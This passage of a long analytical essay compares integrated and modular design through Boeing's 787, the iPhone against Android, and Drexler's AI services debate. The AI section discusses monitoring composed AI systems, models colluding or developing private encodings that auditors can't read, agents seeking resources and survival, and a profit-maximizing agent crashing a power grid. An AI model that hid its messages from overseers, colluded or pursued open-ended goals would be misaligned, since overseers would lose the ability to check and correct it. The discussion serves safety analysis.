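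This fits what happened at the joints between the 787's sections, and Albaugh's later view that Boeing should have kept many of the key technologies closer. But Allworth wrote while the 787 was grounded over battery fires that regulators were still investigating, so the delays are better evidence for his argument than the fires.

His argument concerns how well engineers understand a product, while Christensen's theory also depends on what customers need. Airlines wanted lower fuel costs, and standard interfaces would have reduced performance somewhat, but no airline had to choose between an integrated 787 and a modular one. Although Boeing divided the design work, the aircraft it sold still had tightly coupled parts, and airlines had ordered 895 by November 2008. The 787 is therefore good evidence that dividing a poorly understood design is expensive, but it provides little evidence of which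 architecture customers prefer.

Poor management and a 2008 strike by more than 25,000 Boeing workers also caused part of the delay. Sodhi and Tang say that the first 787 leadership team lacked experience in managing supply chains and didn't check its partners' abilities carefully enough. Tang noted that Boeing had copied the structure of a supply chain that Toyota had taken fifty years to perfect. Better managers could have discovered many of the problems sooner, but they would still have had to renegotiate designs that affected several partners.

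Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared outsourcing at Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing, and found results that ranged from great success to severe delays. So outsourcing alone can't explain the delays. Similar trouble can also occur without outsourcing, as in 2006, when Airbus had to delay its A380 because wiring from one of its own sites didn't fit sections from another.

Financial targets help explain why Boeing chose its plan. Allworth suggested that executives from McDonnell Douglas, which merged with Boeing in 1997, wanted to risk less of Boeing's money because they were used to military contracts in which the government paid for development as it proceeded. The Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing* similarly blamed a focus on short-term profit after the merger. Financial targets could have contributed to the poor fit between two barrels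 only indirectly, by leading Boeing to divide the work before its engineers were ready.

The strongest alternative to Allworth's explanation is that the composite material was untried, and Boeing might have made wrinkled barrels in its own factory too. The aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia told MIT Technology Review that the partner model "might have worked with traditional designs" but was sure to fail with composites and new techniques. If he was right, the material and the division of work made each other's problems worse. Nobody built a composite 787 in-house or an aluminium one with the same partners, so we can't tell how much of the delay each would have caused alone.

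### What Boeing needed to know first

The Christensen Institute's conditions for a modular interface suggest that Boeing should have checked whether its engineers knew which attributes of a joint mattered, including the strength and electrical behaviour of the fasteners and the order in which workers would attach everything nearby. It should also have checked that they had a common way to measure each barrel. A large barrel sags slightly under its own weight, so two partners could get different results if they supported their barrels differently.

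The hardest condition to meet is that no unpredictable dependencies remain. Engineers can't show this from a drawing if they have never built anything similar. Boeing could have built and joined the first full set of sections with its partners at one site, then written the specifications and outsourced the work. It would probably have missed the four-year schedule, but the first delivery came about eight years after the 2003 decision anyway.

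Boeing also needed to design the joints to suit the way it divided the work, as Hart-Smith said it had done with the 737. The Wichita factory used to ship fuselages as three separate barrels, which never lined up properly in Seattle. When Boeing made Wichita responsible for completing the whole fuselage, engineers replaced the joints between finished barrels with upper and lower panels that workers could adjust.

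Where dependencies between components remain unknown, a company needs the staff and the contractual right to change both sides of an interface. ASML bought its components but kept the necessary knowledge. Hart-Smith doubted that Boeing could do the same if it stopped making things, because its future engineers would have nowhere to learn how to write a good specification.

Even an interface that the industry knows well can need more work on a new aircraft. Airlines have long been able to choose between engine makers, and Boeing wanted them to be able to swap a General Electric engine on a 787 for a Rolls-Royce one in 24 hours. Sodhi and Tang report that the change took 15 days because of technical difficulties and incompatible parts.

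## Why the iPhone stayed integrated, from 2007

In June 2007, shortly before the iPhone went on sale, Christensen told BusinessWeek that "the probability of success is going to be limited". In the third quarter of 2026, Apple took half of global smartphone revenue, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Smartphones : Apple détient 50 % du chiffre d'affaires mondial* (2026). Boeing's trouble with the 787 suggests that a company can divide up a design too early. The iPhone raises the opposite question of why an integrated design can keep its advantage for so long against good modular rivals.

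### What Christensen predicted

Christensen based his 2007 forecast on his claim about disruption rather than his claim about architecture. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* quotes the interview in which he called the iPhone a sustaining technology relative to Nokia. He meant that Apple was offering a better phone to customers Nokia already wanted, so Nokia would fight hard to keep them. It did, but its engineers had built its Symbian software for keypads and struggled to adapt it to touchscreens. In 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

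His later forecasts did come from the claim about architecture. In 2012 he compared the iPhone with phones running Google's Android operating system and said, "I worry that modularity will do its work on Apple." The next year, Lorek reported, he told an audience of entrepreneurs that he prayed for Apple and that buyers would move to cheaper Android phones. In remarks that Climateer Invest (2013) reprinted, he praised Android's "consummate modularity", which let hundreds of people in Vietnam and China assemble phones.

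He was right that most phones would run Android. He had also warned that modular PCs had reduced Apple to a minor computer maker, but Apple did not become a minor phone maker.

Christensen first saw the iPhone as a fancy mobile phone and only later realized that it was also disruptive to laptops, according to a New Yorker profile quoted by Elmer-DeWitt (2012) in *What the iPhone wrought*. This makes the iPhone's success fit his theory, but only by choosing a different industry for comparison after the result was known. As Danco (2019) objects in *Disruption Theory is Real, but Wrong*, the theory isn't much use if people can recognize this kind of disruption only in retrospect. Like some BlackBerry models, the iPhone was both a handheld computer and a phone, so Christensen's 2004 statements could have supported either an integrated or a modular design.

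### Two ways to make a phone

Apple designs the iPhone and writes its operating system, iOS, which it doesn't license to other phone makers. The first iPhone used a Samsung processor and an Infineon modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network. Apple began using processors of its own design in 2010. It bought most of Intel's phone modem business in 2019 but didn't sell a phone with its own modem until 2025. Apple says that when a network is busy, the iPhone's processor can now signal to the modem which data is most urgent. Two companies could agree on such a signal too, but a company that designs both chips can try it without negotiating.

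The iPhone did very well for 18 years with other companies' modems, so Apple didn't need to design every important part. It still buys screens, memory and camera sensors, and it pays other companies to manufacture its chips and assemble its phones. Apple controls the iPhone's design much more completely than it owns the stages of production.

Google develops Android and lets many companies use it. A typical phone maker combines it with a processor from Qualcomm or MediaTek and parts from other suppliers. At first, the interface between Android and the code that controls the chips was poorly defined. When Google released a new version, the chip maker often had to revise that code before the phone maker could adapt the update, so many phones got updates late or never. In 2017 Google introduced a fixed interface, which let phone makers update either Android or the chip code without waiting for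 the other. A modular design can therefore make a product worse for its users, and designers can sometimes fix this with a better interface.

### Units, revenue and profit

The table shows the largest phone makers' shares for July to September 2026. The shares of phones shipped come from the research firm IDC, as reported in IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026). The revenue shares and Apple's average price are estimates by Counterpoint, another research firm, reported in The Geek's *Apple получила 50% выручки рынка смартфонов при доле поставок в 21%*. Samsung's average price comes from Elbadil's *سامسونج تتصدر شحنات الهواتف الذكية عالميًا بحصة 22% في الربع الثالث*.

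| | Apple | Samsung | Xiaomi | OPPO | vivo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of phones shipped | 22.4% | 22.6% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Share of revenue | 50% | 19% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Average price | $1,031 | $367 | – | – | – |

Nearly all phones run Android except those made by Apple and by the Chinese company Huawei, which now has its own operating system. Android phones therefore far outsell iPhones in units, but Apple earns as much revenue as all other phone makers combined.

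Apple's share of smartphone revenue varies widely by season. It was 43% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global smartphone revenues Q3 2025* (2025), and 59% in the next quarter, when Apple's newest phones were selling, according to MacTech's *Apple witnessed the highest revenue growth among the top five brands* (2026). Estimates also differ between research firms. For the first quarter of 2026, TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) puts Apple's share at 53%, while Counterpoint's estimate is 48%, as reported in Sohail's *Apple iPhone top global revenue share for Q1 2026*.

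The 2026 figures probably overstate how much Apple gained by its own efforts, because AI data centres have created a shortage of memory chips. Shivam reports in *Apple, Samsung pull ahead as memory crisis hits smartphone market in Q2* that memory can be 59% of the cost of parts in a phone that sells for $100 to $400, but just over a quarter in one above $800. If memory prices rose by another 20%, parts would cost about 12% more for the cheap phone and only about 5% more for the expensive one. The 2025 figures are therefore a fairer guide. Apple was already slightly ahead that year, with 20% of units to Samsung's 19%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global smartphone shipments grew 2 percent YoY in 2025* (2025).

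Profit is harder to compare, because Apple doesn't report the iPhone's profit separately and Counterpoint sells its estimates for each brand to subscribers. But Apple's share of profit is probably larger than its share of revenue. For example, if Apple had half the industry's revenue and kept 30% of it as profit, while its rivals kept 5% of theirs on average, Apple would make 86% of the industry's profit.

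### Thompson's argument

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, gave the best-known explanation of why Christensen was wrong. In 2013 he predicted that modular phones wouldn't beat the iPhone. He agreed that integrated products win at first, but argued that Christensen had studied products bought mainly by businesses, such as disk drives and PCs, and that consumers choose differently.

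A manager who orders 500 computers compares prices and specifications, and usually won't use the computers. Stratechery cites an estimate by the analyst Benedict Evans that companies bought about 75% of PCs in the 1990s. A modular PC could win these buyers by meeting the specification for less money, even if it was annoying to use. People who buy their own phones notice when they are annoying to use. Thompson argued that a product assembled from separately designed parts always has such annoyances, however good the parts are.

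Thompson also argued that ease of use is the quality consumers value most, and that a product can't have too much of it. He wrote in 2010 that nobody switches to a worse product because the better one was too enjoyable. In 2013 the iPhone had a lower screen resolution and fewer camera pixels than some competitors, but Thompson thought that its touchscreen felt better and that the larger size of its camera's pixels mattered more than their number. If he was right, an engineer who compared specifications might think the iPhone was falling behind even though its users found it better.

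His prediction was correct, though many analysts expected the opposite at the time. Stratechery's *AI Integration and Modularization* adds that Apple's Mac is now dominant among consumers too.

However, the Macintosh's history counts against the claim that ease of use can't be overshot. By Thompson's own account, the Macintosh declined sharply once Windows 95 was "good enough", so Windows didn't have to match its ease of use. Thompson could reply that businesses were buying most of the PCs, but then the type of buyer would explain the decline, and there could still be a point beyond which consumers don't value more ease of use.

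Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2* objects more generally that nobody values anything infinitely. Almost nobody would buy a $10,000 iPhone, even if its processor, storage and data connection were ten times better. This doesn't quite answer Thompson, because the improvements in the example are mostly to specifications. But the point also holds for ease of use. Buyers may like every improvement and still refuse to pay for the next one, and Christensen's theory needs only this weaker kind of overshoot.

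Thompson's other consumer examples include expensive handbags and game consoles. Handbags are weak evidence about architecture because they have no interfaces between competing suppliers' parts. They show that people pay for brands and appearance, which could also explain the iPhone's success. Game consoles are a better example because their makers have kept them closed. But recent PlayStation and Xbox consoles both use AMD processors, so a closed product can still contain a supplier's chip.

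Thompson also says that the drawbacks of modular design can't be measured, which makes his claim hard to test. If sales are the only evidence that the iPhone is easier to use, it is circular to explain those sales by ease of use. Researchers could ask people who have used neither system to do the same tasks on both, and record their mistakes and how long they take. They could also compare the phones that companies buy for their staff with the phones that people of similar income buy for themselves. If Thompson is right, Apple should do much better among phones that people buy for themselves.

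### Cheap phones and expensive phones

A defender of Christensen can answer that his theory predicts Android's larger share of units, since modular products should win the less demanding tiers while integrated ones hold the top. Figures for the first half of 2026 in iClarified's *Apple Captures 65% of Premium Smartphone Market as Segment Hits Record High* (2026) fit this well. Apple sold 65% of phones that cost more than $600, and such phones were 29% of all sales, so these iPhones were about 19% of all phones sold. Apple's total share was 20–21%, so it sold only about 2% of the phones that cost $600 or less.

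We can check this reply against sales figures for each price tier. It implies that cheap phones should be modular, and they overwhelmingly are. It also implies that modular phones should win higher tiers as they become good enough for the customers there, which is a harder test. The first Android phone went on sale in 2008, and eighteen years later Apple still has about two-thirds of the most expensive tier, even though Android phones have improved enormously. A defender of the theory has to explain why these customers still aren't satisfied with modular phones.

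Price is also a poor measure of need. Some people buy an expensive phone because they edit video on it, and others because they have plenty of money. Analysts who call everyone who pays $1,000 demanding are assuming that phones fall short of those buyers' needs, which is what they were supposed to measure.

Apple's plans may provide a better test of Christensen's theory. DW reports that the company is moving into the mid-range with cheaper models aimed at price-sensitive Android users. If Apple won many of these buyers at similar prices, that would count against the theory, because their Android phones should already be good enough. But the memory shortage is making cheap Android phones more expensive, so a gain in the next year or two would be hard to interpret.

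### Have needs kept rising?

A second defence is that smartphones never became good enough. Horace Dediu, the analyst behind Asymco, argued in 2010 that phones still fell short and therefore needed an integrated design. He applied the theory before the outcome was known, and got a better answer than Christensen did two years later. But he added that anyone who disagreed would have to believe phones had reached the limit of what was technologically possible. Christensen's theory sets a much lower threshold, since a product can be good enough for its users long before engineers run out of ways to improve it.

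Cameras are the best example of a need that grew. The first iPhone took two-megapixel photographs and couldn't record video. Better cameras and apps such as Instagram led many people to take and share far more pictures, which gave them more use for a better camera. Engineers now improve phone photographs partly by combining several quick exposures, which requires the sensor, processor and software to work closely together. This favours integration, but not necessarily Apple's kind, since Google's first Pixel won praise for its photographs in 2016 with a standard Qualcomm processor.

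AI that runs on the phone could be another growing need, because it uses a lot of memory and processing power. But it can't explain the iPhone's past success, and it doesn't seem to explain recent sales either, since Omdia's *Global Smartphone Market Shrinks 20% in 3Q26 as Memory Crisis Reshapes Competition* (2026) says AI is "not yet a major purchase driver" for consumers.

Many people also seem to have phones that are good enough for them. People now keep a phone for almost four years before replacing it. My Mobile India's *iPhones Now Account For One in Four Active Smartphones Globally* attributes this partly to small hardware improvements and partly to a thriving second-hand market. If customers were badly underserved, they would probably replace their phones sooner, though higher prices also make them wait.

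Prices suggest the opposite, since the average iPhone cost about 2.8 times as much as the average Samsung phone in the third quarter of both 2025 and 2026, and the gap isn't closing. But Samsung sells many cheap phones, and its best ones cost about as much as Apple's. In 2025 the basic iPhone 17 and Galaxy S25 both started at $799 in the United States. People will evidently pay a lot for a better phone, but these prices don't show whether they will pay more for an integrated one.

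Every's version of the defence is much harder to test. Its list of what people want from a phone includes a battery that lasts forever and storage that never runs out. No phone will ever provide these, so by this standard the theory could explain the iPhone's success in any year. Every admits that Christensen didn't use the theory this way and kept expecting Android to disrupt Apple. To make the defence testable, someone would have to choose a threshold now, such as two days of battery life for a typical user, and predict that Apple will lose share among people whose phones reach it.

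### Apps, brand and the cost of switching

Apple's profits may depend more on how hard it is to leave the iPhone than on how well its parts fit together. An iPhone owner who moves to Android may have to buy some apps again, replace a watch that works only with the iPhone and give up features shared with friends and family. If avoiding these losses is worth $200 to the owner, an equally good Android phone has to be more than $200 cheaper to make switching worthwhile. The New Indian Express' *Apple eyes highest market share in smartphones* quotes a Counterpoint analyst who expects rivals to find it increasingly difficult to make Apple's users switch. In 2024, the US Justice Department accused Apple of illegally making switching harder, which Apple denies.

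Android has an app store too, but a Samsung owner can move to a Xiaomi phone and keep most apps. The difficulty of leaving Android therefore protects Google much more than it protects Samsung, partly because Android's modular design lets many companies use the same operating system.

Apple's exclusive control of iOS, however, doesn't require an integrated design, because a company can refuse to license an operating system that would run well on other companies' hardware. Apple licensed its Macintosh system to other computer makers in 1995, and their machines ran it. When Steve Jobs returned in 1997, Apple ended the arrangement because the clones were taking its sales. Customers of such a company stay because it owns something they can't get elsewhere. This explanation is closer to the idea of a bottleneck than to Christensen's theory or Thompson's.

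This explanation can't account for the iPhone's first few years, because nobody had iPhone apps to lose in 2007 and Apple's app store didn't open until 2008. It works better for later profits, and two comparisons could test it. People buying their first smartphone have no iPhone apps to lose by choosing Android, so they should choose the iPhone much less often than existing iPhone owners with similar incomes. The European Union has also required Apple to allow other app stores on the iPhone since 2024. If control of apps explains Apple's profits, they should fall there compared with places that have no such rule. The rule should have less effect if integration explains them.

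### Android makers that design their own chips

Several Android phone makers design their own processors, even though they could buy good ones. Samsung and Huawei have used their own for more than a decade, Google introduced one in 2021, and Xiaomi launched a new high-end processor in 2025. This is some evidence that they still don't think modular phones are good enough at the top of the market, but they may also want to pay Qualcomm less. Huawei also had reason to become more self-sufficient, because US restrictions cut it off from many suppliers and from Google's apps.

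Designing a chip makes sense mainly for companies that sell many expensive phones. Apple accounted for 20% of the 1.26 billion phones IDC counted in 2025, or about 250 million. If a processor costs $500 million to design, the design cost is $2 per phone for Apple but $50 for a company that uses it in only ten million phones. OPPO closed its chip design company in 2023, citing the economy and a weak phone market.

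A phone doesn't always become more integrated when its maker also makes the processor. Samsung has sold the same Galaxy models with its own processor in some countries and Qualcomm's in others, so the processor was replaceable even when Samsung made it. Making the processor gave Samsung control over it, but in 2020 reviewers often found that the Galaxy S20 with Samsung's processor was slower and had a shorter battery life than the Qualcomm version.

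### Phones with replaceable parts

Some companies tried to make the hardware itself modular. In 2013 Motorola, then owned by Google, announced Project Ara, a plan for a phone frame with slots for the processor, screen, battery, camera and other parts, so owners could replace one part instead of the whole phone. But buyers wanted thin phones with long battery life, and every module needed a case and connectors, which took up space and added weight.

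By 2016 Google had moved the processor, screen and battery of its modular phone into the frame and left six slots for other modules. Rafa Camargo, who led the engineering, said that in the company's studies most people didn't care about swapping the core parts and expected them to work. Google cancelled the project that September. LG released a phone that year with a removable base for attachments such as a camera grip, but dropped the design from its next model.

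These failures fit Christensen's theory, because phones still fell short on size and battery life. They also fit Thompson's, because the modules made the phone more awkward to use. So they don't help us choose between the two theories, but they show that the level of the interface matters. Ara's slots made the phone thicker, which Android's interface between software and chips doesn't do.

The Dutch company Fairphone has sold phones with replaceable batteries, screens and cameras since 2015. It sells far fewer phones than Apple or Samsung, mostly to people who want to repair a phone and keep it for many years.

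## Drexler's AI services and the case for unified agents, from 2019

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that many bounded AI services could together do everything a unified agent with goals of its own could do. Many researchers who study advanced AI had assumed it would be such an agent, and Drexler thought they were wrong to imagine it as a kind of mind. Phone makers can sell both integrated and modular phones and compare sales, but these researchers have had to argue about the architecture of something nobody has built.

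### Services that build services

Each service does one kind of task, so any fixed set of services leaves gaps. Drexler's solution is to treat building a new service as another task that services can do. Suppose a port wants to predict which of its cranes will break down, and no existing service can. One service would work out what the port's managers want, asking them about anything unclear. Others would suggest a design, train a model on the port's maintenance records, test it, and monitor it in use. Each of these jobs has an end, and the finished crane service doesn't need to be able to build AI.

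In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler called such a collection of services "comprehensive" rather than "general". The collection could eventually do any task, although no single service could do every task.

Services could also take over much of AI research, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. Drexler describes stable systems building other stable systems, whereas forecasters had usually imagined one agent rewriting itself. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report in 2019, noticed that Drexler had revised his ideas about nanotechnology in the same way, replacing self-copying machines with factories that don't copy themselves.

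An AI service can have extensive knowledge and still perform only one task. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the hypothetical example of a translation app that handles multilingual puns better than any human but still only translates.

Drexler presented his model partly as a forecast and partly as advice on building AI safely. The advice could be good even if the forecast is wrong.

### Why separate services might compete well

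Drexler expected few direct links between most skills. A traffic planner, for example, rarely needs celestial mechanics or ancient Greek. In a design structure matrix with one row for each skill, most cells would be empty. He attributed the scarcity of links to the tasks themselves rather than to the limits of human minds.

Drexler also thought that focused parts are easier to train. To train a system end to end, developers need a final result to train it against. They can score a translator on its translations, but no single score covers translation, traffic and chemistry. Developers can also reuse a focused part, so a bank, a hospital and an archive could all use the same service to read handwriting.

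Separating development from use has advantages too. A carmaker can collect millions of miles of driving experience a day from all its cars, use it to train one improved system, and test that system before installing it. It can't test a system as thoroughly if the system keeps changing itself after it's installed.

Drexler concluded that unified agents "offer no compelling value". In emails to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, he added that calling an agent unified only hides the mechanism it needs to combine its skills, and that the same mechanism should also work between services.

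### Shah's objection

Shah, who wrote a widely read summary of the report, disagreed. He claimed that with enough data, computing power and model size, an integrated system will outperform a structured one on any given task. He used "structured" to describe systems composed of parts with separate, understandable jobs. He expected structured systems to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated ones to replace them gradually.

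His main evidence was that researchers in computer vision and language processing had replaced chains of separate stages with end-to-end training and got much better results. Robotics seemed to be going the same way. He also pointed out that people understand each other far better by intuition than through psychologists' explicit theories.

The examples from computer vision and language are good evidence about single tasks with plenty of data, but weaker evidence about the kind of system Drexler had in mind, which has to do thousands of tasks. Shah also limited his claim to the kinds of cases that appear in a system's training, and accepted that a structured system would cope better with unfamiliar ones.

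Two years later Shah added that harder tasks require more data, more computing power and larger models. As these resources grow, integrated systems take over one task after another, while developers use structured systems for tasks that were previously too hard for any AI. He expected this to continue until AI reached roughly human level, and made no forecast for the period long after that.

### The reverse of Christensen's order

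Christensen expected integrated products to come first, whereas Shah expected them to come second:

| | At first | Later | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Christensen** | Integrated | Modular | Products offer more than customers can use |
| **Shah** | Structured | Integrated | Data, computing power and model size grow |

Both think that interfaces limit how well a system can eventually perform. But an engineer who designs an integrated computer already understands circuits, so standard interfaces would reduce performance from the start. A neural network has to learn nearly everything from examples, so developers who divide its task into stages give it knowledge that it would otherwise need a lot of data and computing power to learn.

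The bill-paying system from the first section shows how this help can later become a limit. Its developers know that an invoice has a payee, an amount and a date, so they put these fields in the form that connects the two models. If they have only a thousand invoices to train on, an end-to-end system may not learn which details matter, and the composed system will do better. With a hundred million invoices, the end-to-end system may also learn that a handwritten "half already paid" changes the amount owed. The form has no field for such notes, so the first model can't pass them on, however good it becomes. The developers could add a field, but only after somebody notices the problem.

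Now suppose the resources available for training start at 10 units and grow tenfold every two years:

| Task | Composed system becomes useful | End-to-end system overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | Before year 0 (1 unit) | Year 0 (10 units) |
| Driving a taxi | Year 2 (100 units) | Year 4 (1,000 units) |
| Running a drug trial | Year 6 (10,000 units) | Year 8 (100,000 units) |

In year 3, composed systems drive the taxis, and in year 7 they run the drug trials. An observer in either year would see composed systems doing the most advanced work and might conclude that Shah was wrong, although end-to-end systems would overtake them a year later. To test his claim, researchers have to follow the same task for several years.

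They also have to decide in advance how much data and computing power, and how large a model, would be enough. Otherwise a defender of the claim can always say that a composed system is ahead only because its rival needs more of these, just as a defender of Christensen can say that a product was never good enough. McCluskey proposed a more definite test of modularity in 2019. He expected a self-driving car to contain more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was right, and fewer if he was wrong.

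Christensen and Shah could each be right about a different period. Shah's claim is about performance, and Christensen's theory is that customers eventually stop paying for more performance. A task could therefore move from a modular system to an end-to-end one, then back to a modular one once users care more about price and variety. On this view, integrated AI should do best in the middle period, when developers can afford to train it but it still isn't good enough for its users.

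### Tasks that are hard to divide

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before a single system could do nearly everything. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) doubted that services could compete with unified agents in the long run. He gave his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he revised as he went. If one service had understood the ideas and another had written the essay, they would have needed to exchange that impression constantly.

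Ngo accepted that advanced AI might contain modules. He objected to the requirement that people specify, or even understand, what each module does, because people don't know the best way to divide up thinking. He pointed out that without that requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

He also observed that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, developers might save effort by building one system with all of them, much as one shell does several jobs in Ulrich's trailer. Drexler could reply that the shared faculties can be a service too, an example of what Baldwin and Clark call inversion. But a service that does part of the thinking for every task would be quite general.

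The economist Robin Hanson defended Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, which treated the dispute as one about "lumps", groups of tasks that would be much less efficient if separate services did them. Economists ask a similar question about what a firm should make and what it should buy. A firm usually does better to make things that need close coordination with its main decisions, or that are hard to specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to take over the economy, but most scholars now think this wouldn't happen even without regulation. Hanson thought Drexler's critics were similarly overestimating the advantages of size, and noted that even the best machine learning systems had a lot of internal structure.

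This is a good reason to distrust the intuition that one big system must be more efficient, but firms differ from neural networks. A large firm has trouble partly because its employees have interests of their own and its managers can't watch everyone, and a model trained as a whole may not have these problems. The structure inside a network also doesn't help a customer who wants to replace one part of it.

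### Tools and agents

A tool gives a person an answer to act on, whereas an agent acts on its own answer. Before Drexler's report, Gwern (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools. An agent can improve things that a tool leaves to its user, including its own thinking, for example by choosing which data to examine next.

In Drexler's model, separate services could make such improvements. Shah still mostly agreed with Gwern because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

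An agent also doesn't have to wait for a person's approval. Drexler accepted that this gives owners a strong reason to let AI make quick tactical decisions in trading and battle. He thought the pressure would be much weaker for strategic decisions, because more is at stake, speed matters less, and people can compare several pieces of advice before choosing. McCluskey estimated that human checks might delay a cure for cancer by hours or months, and expected most people to accept the delay for safety.

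The company developing the cure might be less patient, especially if it had competitors. Ngo expected owners to remove a chief executive who could no longer improve on an AI's advice. Several narrow systems might then merge into one with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. He reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats.

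### After large language models

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Developers have since built many products on foundation models, which they train on very broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services") argues that the report neglected such models and gave readers the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task.

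Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialized systems. He said language models had significantly weakened his argument that unified agents would be more complex than services, though not decisively. He now thought people would probably build such agents, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable.

The success of foundation models doesn't show that Drexler was wrong about the links between skills. A model may use the same grammar and reasoning for chemistry and Greek without using any chemistry to translate Homer. This fits Ngo's point about shared faculties better. One reader of Shah's exchange with Drexler suggested connecting the inner layers of a network that plays a video game to those of one that translates Greek, to see whether training strengthens the connections.

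A single foundation model can also provide many services. It can translate a contract for one customer and check a program for another, in two sessions that share no memory. The model is integrated, but each customer buys a bounded service. This may be why people disagree about whether Drexler was right. One commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* saw a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as a group of interacting services.

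In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) made a new argument for specialization, based on cost. Training a model takes computing power roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the amount of data. Developers get the best results if they increase both together, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computing power to train. With the computing power needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned), they could train 100 models with 50 billion each. Together these would have ten times as many parameters, and each would be cheaper to run.

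However, each small model would have to learn language and basic reasoning separately. If this took up half of each model, the hundred models would hold about five times as much distinct knowledge as the large one, not ten. They would also need ten times as much training data in total, although they could share some of it. Drexler acknowledges other difficulties, such as finding experts to select the data and getting the models to work together, but expects AI to reduce them. He thinks large models will remain useful as specialists in coordinating the smaller ones.

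His main example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It shows that one model can coordinate many specialized parts. But since a single model does the planning, one could also describe Biomni as a unified agent with an unusually large harness, so the example doesn't settle which side was right.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that systems composed of multiple components have become dominant. Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) also argue for specialization in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. But Shah's view also allows composed systems to dominate the hardest tasks at any given time, so the present success of these systems doesn't refute him. Direct comparisons, which researchers began to publish in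 2023, are better evidence.

### Messages that people can read

Modular AI could be safer because people can see what each service receives and sends, even if they can't tell how it works inside. If the first model in the bill-paying system receives only invoices, its developers have a good idea of what information it could have about the company. An auditor can also compare each form with its invoice. A unified agent may carry out the equivalent steps using millions of numbers that no one knows how to interpret.

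Bounded tasks could make AI safer too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler replied that this applies to goals about the long-term future. A translation service that only has to finish translating a sentence would gain nothing from acquiring more computers.

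Services can also check each other's work. Drexler argued that AI systems would find it hard to conspire if there were many of them, they were trained differently, they had no memory of earlier rounds, and any one of them could expose the rest. Suppose ten critics each have a 30% chance of noticing that a plan is deceptive. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice 97% of the time. If all ten are copies of the same model and miss the same things, the chance is still 30%. Services that share a foundation model may therefore provide much less protection than the same number of independent ones. Drexler thinks developers can make them different enough through further training and different instructions.

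Joint training could remove much of this protection, because the two bill-paying models might develop a private way of writing amounts. The auditor could still record every form but wouldn't know what it meant. Shah warned that the more developers integrate their services, the harder it is to know what information a service lacks or to notice malicious behaviour.

Drexler expects models to communicate increasingly through vectors (lists of numbers taken from inside the models) because text carries less of what they have computed. He still thinks specialized parts will remain comprehensible. People may understand what each part is for, but they would need another tool to read the messages, and they would have to trust its translation. So a system can be modular enough for a customer to replace any part and still be very hard to monitor.

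If readable messages reduce performance, developers must accept that loss to use them. Christensen's theory suggests they will be least willing to do so while AI isn't good enough for its users.

### An agent sold as a service

A modular market can still contain dangerous agents. Drexler counts agents as one kind of service, and an interface specifies only what a module must accept and deliver. IBM's rules let disk drive makers put whatever they liked inside, and a company that buys AI services would similarly not control how they work inside. It might buy services for translation, accounting and increasing profits from three different firms, and the third service could still be an agent with an open-ended goal.

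In Drexler's example of how badly this could go, somebody gives an AI system full access to the internet and trains it to maximize the money in certain accounts. The system might bet on share prices falling, then crash a power grid to make them fall.

People could also assemble an agent from bounded services, a possibility Wei Dai raised in a comment on Shah's summary. Shah replied that a service that makes plans and one that carries them out could both be bounded, and that the pair wouldn't seek things like resources or its own survival. Dai answered that a service asked for a plan to cure cancer might still propose one that involved causing human extinction or deceiving anyone who might object. A developer in a hurry could also leave out whatever made the plans suitable for people to check. Shah admitted that he had been wrong about this, though he still thought such aims would be easier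 to deal with in a plan than in the AI system itself. He later added that nobody would have trained the combination as a whole to pursue a single goal, and that people could inspect its plans. Dai was right that limiting how long a service spends planning doesn't limit what its plan includes.

Someone also has to decide which services to use for a new task. Ngo argued that an overseer service that did this well would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to run for the full length of its plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, and that they would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete. Drexler has since acknowledged that a coordinating model could direct enormous AI resources while having few capabilities itself.

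A regulator would therefore learn more about this risk by asking whether each service's task has an end, how long the service runs, and what it can spend or change without approval. It can't judge the risk by counting the services in a system or the firms that sell them. McCluskey suggested watching whether developers have to give their systems broad goals to compete, because that would mean Drexler's model no longer describes AI well and the risks are high.

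## Single agents and composed systems compared, from 2023

The many comparisons of integrated and modular AI published since 2023 don't all compare the same thing. Some compare one network, trained end to end, with a chain of separately trained models. Many more give the same task to one agent and to a group of agents that send each other messages, usually with the same model behind every agent. A few test one model in two different harnesses. A group of agents can perform worse than a single agent for reasons unrelated to training, so each comparison needs its own explanation.

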